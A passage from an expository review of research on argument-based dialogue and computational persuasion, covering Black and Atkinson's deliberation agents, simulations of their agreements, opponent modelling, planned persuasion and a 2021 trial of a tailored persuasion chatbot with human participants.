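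The strategy even determines how the recipient refuses, which here is by proposing the bus because it's cheap. When the proponent hears this argument, it wrongly concludes that the recipient doesn't care about cost. The mistake does no harm in this dialogue because the proponent also finds a cheap bus agreeable, so the two agree on it. But an agent that kept its scores would start the next dialogue with a false belief about the recipient.

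A rule for raising scores might prevent this, but Black and Atkinson leave open when an agent should raise a score. In the 2010 paper, they had suggested that an agent who hears an argument from cost could take it as a sign that the other agent cares about cost. That inference is weaker in the 2011 system, where the recipient may mention cost only because it thinks the proponent cares about it. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, define an update for a different kind of model, which lists the sets of beliefs the other agent might hold. The update removes only the sets that an honest agent's replies rule out, so a model that includes the true set at the start never loses it.

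## How good the agreements are, and later work on computational persuasion, 2011 to 2026

A good model of the recipient can help two agents agree on an action, but they may still agree before either has mentioned what is wrong with it.

### An agreement that both agents would reject

Black and Atkinson illustrate the problem in symbols, with two actions and four values. Their example fits two agents choosing where their owners should meet, if action a1 is the office, a2 is a café, and the values v1 to v4 are access, cost, convenience and quiet.

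- Agent 1 knows that the office is cheap (a1 promotes v2) and that the café has steps at the door (a2 demotes v1). It ranks quiet first, then convenience, cost and access.
- Agent 2 knows that the café is convenient (a2 promotes v3) but noisy (a2 demotes v4). It ranks access first, then convenience, cost and quiet.

They need only four moves to agree:

1. Agent 1 opens the dialogue.
2. Agent 2 ranks convenience above quiet, so it finds the café agreeable and argues that it's convenient.
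3. Agent 1 ranks convenience above both cost and access, so it agrees to the café.
4. Agent 2 agrees too.

If the agents pooled their arguments, both would reject the café. Agent 1 would learn about the noise and agent 2 about the steps, and each objection would be based on the value that agent ranks first. Both would accept the office because it's cheap. In the dialogue, they agree on the café whichever agent opens. If agent 2 opens, agent 1 proposes the office, agent 2 says it prefers the café, and they agree on the café one move later.

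Each agent has an objection that would change the other's mind, but doesn't raise it because the agent ranks the value behind the objection last. The strategy puts agreeing ahead of objecting. Reversing that order wouldn't be enough, because an agent may object only to an action it doesn't find agreeable, and both agents find the café agreeable once one of them has proposed it. A perfect recipient model wouldn't help either, since neither agent ever has more than one argument to choose from.

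Black and Atkinson conclude that their strategy is unsuitable if the outcome must be one that each agent would accept if it knew all the arguments. This makes it a poor way to choose a drug, for example. It may be good enough when any agreement will do, such as when choosing a restaurant.

### How often dialogue leads to a good agreement

To find out how the system usually performs, Black and Bentley (2011) ran it on 1.8 million random scenarios in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*. (Katie Bentley worked in a vascular biology laboratory at Cancer Research UK.) Each scenario had two to ten actions, two to ten values and at least two arguments, up to a maximum of one positive and one negative argument for each pairing of an action with a value. They ran 1,000 scenarios for each setting. A program drew the arguments at random, dealt half to each agent and gave each agent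 a random ranking.

They scored each outcome by what the agents would think of it if they pooled their arguments:

- 3 if both agents would find the action agreeable
- 2 if only one of them would
- 1 if neither would
- 0 if they reached no agreement

The café would score 1. For comparison, Black and Bentley used a method in which the agents exchange no arguments. Each agent lists the actions it already finds agreeable, and they look for one that is on both lists. If several actions are on both lists, the method gets the lowest of their scores.

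This simple method failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded, depending on the setting. The simple method produced a better outcome than dialogue in under 3% of runs. With only two actions, however, the two methods tied more often than dialogue won. Dialogue also takes more computing.

Whenever the two lists overlapped, the dialogue also succeeded. Black and Bentley suspected that this might always be true, and it does follow from the strategy. As long as both agents find the same action agreeable, each can still agree to or propose an action, so neither raises an objection. A positive argument can draw an agent away from the shared action only by persuading it to accept another, which the agent that made the argument already accepts. If that never happens, one of them eventually proposes the shared action and the other agrees.

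The agreements got worse as the scenarios included more of the possible arguments. When more than about 80% were present (95% if there were only two values), the agents were likely to agree on an action that neither would accept if it knew all the arguments. In the extreme case, where every possible argument is present, a negative argument about the same action and value always defeats each positive one, so no action is agreeable once the arguments are pooled. Any agreement then scores 1, and the agents reach it only because they haven't heard every argument.

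Black and Bentley doubt that their random scenarios resemble real ones. They ask whether any real application contains more than 75% of the possible arguments, and whether objections are as common as reasons in favour. Some of the scenarios couldn't arise in the system they were testing. In Black and Atkinson's model, an agent can't believe that the same action both promotes and demotes cost, but assigning arguments at random can give one agent both arguments.

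The comparison is also weak because Black and Bentley tested dialogue only against exchanging nothing. Exchanging everything would find an action worth 3 points whenever one existed. They cite the 2011 paper for their system, but when several arguments qualify, their agents assert "some such argument" without consulting a model of the recipient. The simulation is therefore evidence that arguing works better than not arguing, but it doesn't show whether guessing what the other agent cares about improves the result.

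### Other ways of fitting arguments to a recipient

Two other papers at the conference where Black and Atkinson presented their 2011 system also dealt with choosing arguments for a particular recipient.

Besides winning a conversation, an agent may want to be brief, keep some information private or avoid sounding aggressive. *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues* (van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, 2011) arranges such aims in a tree. A teaching agent, for example, might aim to be persuasive by appealing to the audience's values, and friendly by attacking as few of the audience's arguments as possible. The agent argues with itself about which argument to use, given how well each one meets each criterion. Van der Weide and colleagues avoid numerical weights because designers find it hard to say exactly how much more persuasiveness matters than friendliness. An agent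 that reasons this way can also explain its choice to a person. Black and Atkinson's agent, by contrast, considers only the recipient's likely winning value.

Emele, Norman and Parsons (2011), in *Argumentation strategies for plan resourcing*, use numbers, but get them from experience. In their system, one agent needs a resource, such as a helicopter, and other agents have private policies about when they may lend it. A provider might refuse because the forecast shows volcanic ash. Each conversation gives the seeker a new example of a request, its circumstances and the answer, and a learning program turns these examples into rules about what each provider will allow. The seeker then estimates what it stands to gain from asking a given provider:

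expected gain = (reward − price − cost of the information revealed) × chance of a yes

The probability that a provider agrees to a loan is the probability that its policy allows the loan, multiplied by the probability that the resource is available. The seeker approaches the provider with the highest expected gain and can start with the facts most likely to persuade it.

In simulations by Emele and colleagues with one seeker, four providers and 375 possible kinds of task, seekers that learned general rules gained more than seekers that only memorised past answers. After about 200 tasks, a seeker that put all its relevant facts into one message needed only two or three messages per task. Black and Atkinson's recipient model never had this kind of test. But Emele and colleagues model what a provider is allowed to do rather than which values it cares about, and only the seeker is trying to get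 something.

### Planning what to say and when

Black also moved towards one-sided persuasion. In *Automated planning of simple persuasion dialogues* (Black, Coles and Bernardini, 2014), a persuader states its beliefs and a responder says only whether it's convinced yet. The persuader doesn't know what the responder already believes, so it assigns a probability to each possible set of beliefs.

Their example has three kinds of responder. The first (probability 0.4) accepts the conclusion if it has heard belief *b* but not *a*. The second (also 0.4) accepts it if it has heard *a*, whether or not it has heard *b*. Nothing the persuader knows will convince the third (0.2).

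If the persuader states *a* and *b* together, it convinces only the second kind of responder, so its chance of success is 0.4. If it states *b*, waits for an answer and then adds *a* if necessary, it convinces the first two kinds, and its chance is 0.8, the highest possible. Both strategies use the same two beliefs, but the second does better because the first kind of responder is convinced by *b* alone and not by *a* and *b* together.

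Black and colleagues use an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, to make this choice. The planner tracks what the responder might believe after each statement and adds up the probability that the responder has agreed by then. Each time it finds a plan, they ask it for one with a higher chance of success, until no better plan exists. With eight beliefs to choose from and 256 possible sets of responder beliefs, the whole search took 70.22 seconds. The planner found the best plan in 32.54 seconds and spent the rest of the time proving that no plan was better. With nine beliefs, the search took about 41 minutes. These times come from one randomly generated problem of each size and exclude the time needed to determine which sets of beliefs would convince the responder.

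Black and colleagues contrast their approach with the 2011 paper's, saying that the earlier strategy requires certainty about the other agent's preferences. Its main guarantee does require this, but the strategy itself can run on any scores. The more important change is that the persuader in the later work plans a whole sequence of arguments in advance, while the 2011 agent picks the argument that looks best at each turn.

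### Where the probabilities come from

A planner needs a model of the other agent and can build one from past conversations. In 2013, Hadjinikolis, Siantos, Black and colleagues proposed a way to guess which arguments an agent knows from the ones it has already used, in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*. They include the strategy in the 2011 paper among those that rely on a model of the other agent.

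Suppose someone recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper and, when challenged, adds that the chef has won a national award. If another person later mentions the same newspaper article, they may well know about the award too. The agent records a link between the two arguments. The link's weight is the share of agents who used the first argument and then defended it with the second. If six out of ten did so, the weight is 0.6.

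Several arguments that the agent is known to have used may link to the same argument. If two links have weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and are treated as independent, the probability that the agent knows that argument is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. The exact calculation quickly becomes too slow as the number of links grows, so Hadjinikolis and colleagues estimate the probabilities by random sampling. The method also needs data from many conversations, because after only one, every link has a weight of 1.

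This predicts what another agent knows. Black and Atkinson's harder problem, learning what it cares about, remains.

A wrong model can also be worse than none. In an example from Black and Hunter, a responder is convinced if it believes exactly *a*, *b* and *c*, or exactly *b*, *c* and *d*. It starts out believing only *b*, but the persuader thinks it believes either *a* and *b* or *a* and *c*. The persuader states *b* and then *c*, which should convince the responder if the model is right. When it doesn't, the persuader has ruled out every possibility in its model, so it gives up. It would have succeeded if it had ignored the model and gone on to state *a*.

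### Persuading people

Hunter (2016), in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, calls this kind of work computational persuasion, which he defines as the study of the dialogues, user models and strategies that a program needs in order to persuade a person. He has in mind programs that encourage people to exercise, drink less or save energy. He cites Hadjinikolis and colleagues and his own work with Black, but none of the three Black and Atkinson papers.

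In one of Hunter's examples, a program suggests an exercise class. The user finds classes boring, so it suggests indoor climbing, which the user says is too expensive. The program asks whether the user has a job. The user says no, and the program points out that the local sports centre runs a free course for unemployed people. The user picks each reply from a menu, since Hunter didn't expect free conversation to be feasible in the short term. The program also has to weigh the benefit of a longer, more convincing case against the risk that the user will leave before the end.

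Black and Atkinson's agents look for an action that each can accept, and either agent's proposal may win, whereas Hunter's program has its conclusion from the start. Hunter argues that persuasion has no built-in standard of correctness, so an argument can persuade even if it's irrational or untrue. He notes that using such arguments may backfire and raises moral and regulatory problems. Black and Atkinson assume that agents don't mislead one another.

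Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested a persuasion chatbot on people. It argued about whether English universities should keep charging £9,000 a year in tuition fees, always taking the side the participant opposed. It modelled which arguments each participant would believe and which concerns, such as education or student finances, mattered most to them. These concerns are similar to the values in Black and Atkinson's work.

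To build the model, Hadoux and colleagues had groups of 80 people rate how far they agreed with each argument, and another 110 people rank the concerns. They trained a program to predict a new person's ranking from a short personality test and some personal details. At each turn, the chatbot ran 1,000 simulations of how the conversation might continue before choosing its reply. A second chatbot picked its counterarguments at random.

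The tailored chatbot talked to 126 people and the random one to 119. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation.

| | Tailored chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in opinion | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Didn't move | 7.1% | 14.3% |

The change was statistically significant for the tailored chatbot but not for the random one. Hadoux and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring works, though they call the effect modest. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they tested each group's change separately, which doesn't show that one chatbot did better than the other, and the two averages are very close. There was also more movement in the wrong direction after the tailored chatbot than after the random one.

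An earlier study they describe is closer to Black and Atkinson's idea, because the program chose its counterarguments using only the person's ranking of concerns. In that study, which had 100 participants, the program was more persuasive than one that chose counterarguments at random.

The 2021 trial also provides evidence on whether formal rules of argument predict what people will do. In 83% of its conversations, the tailored chatbot answered every argument the person raised, which counts as winning under Dung's rules. Yet only 56% of the people in those conversations moved towards its side at all. Black and Atkinson's agents are designed to accept any argument that survives the attacks on it, so a strategy that works on them may not work on a person.

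Participants in that trial could choose only from arguments that the researchers had prepared. In another study that Hadoux and colleagues describe, people could type their own arguments, and the chatbot searched more than 1,000 stored arguments for the closest match. Language models can now compose both sides of such a conversation without a stored list. The older chatbots could only select an argument, not write one to suit the person, so trials of them can't show whether a language model would be more persuasive if it were given a person's ranking of concerns.
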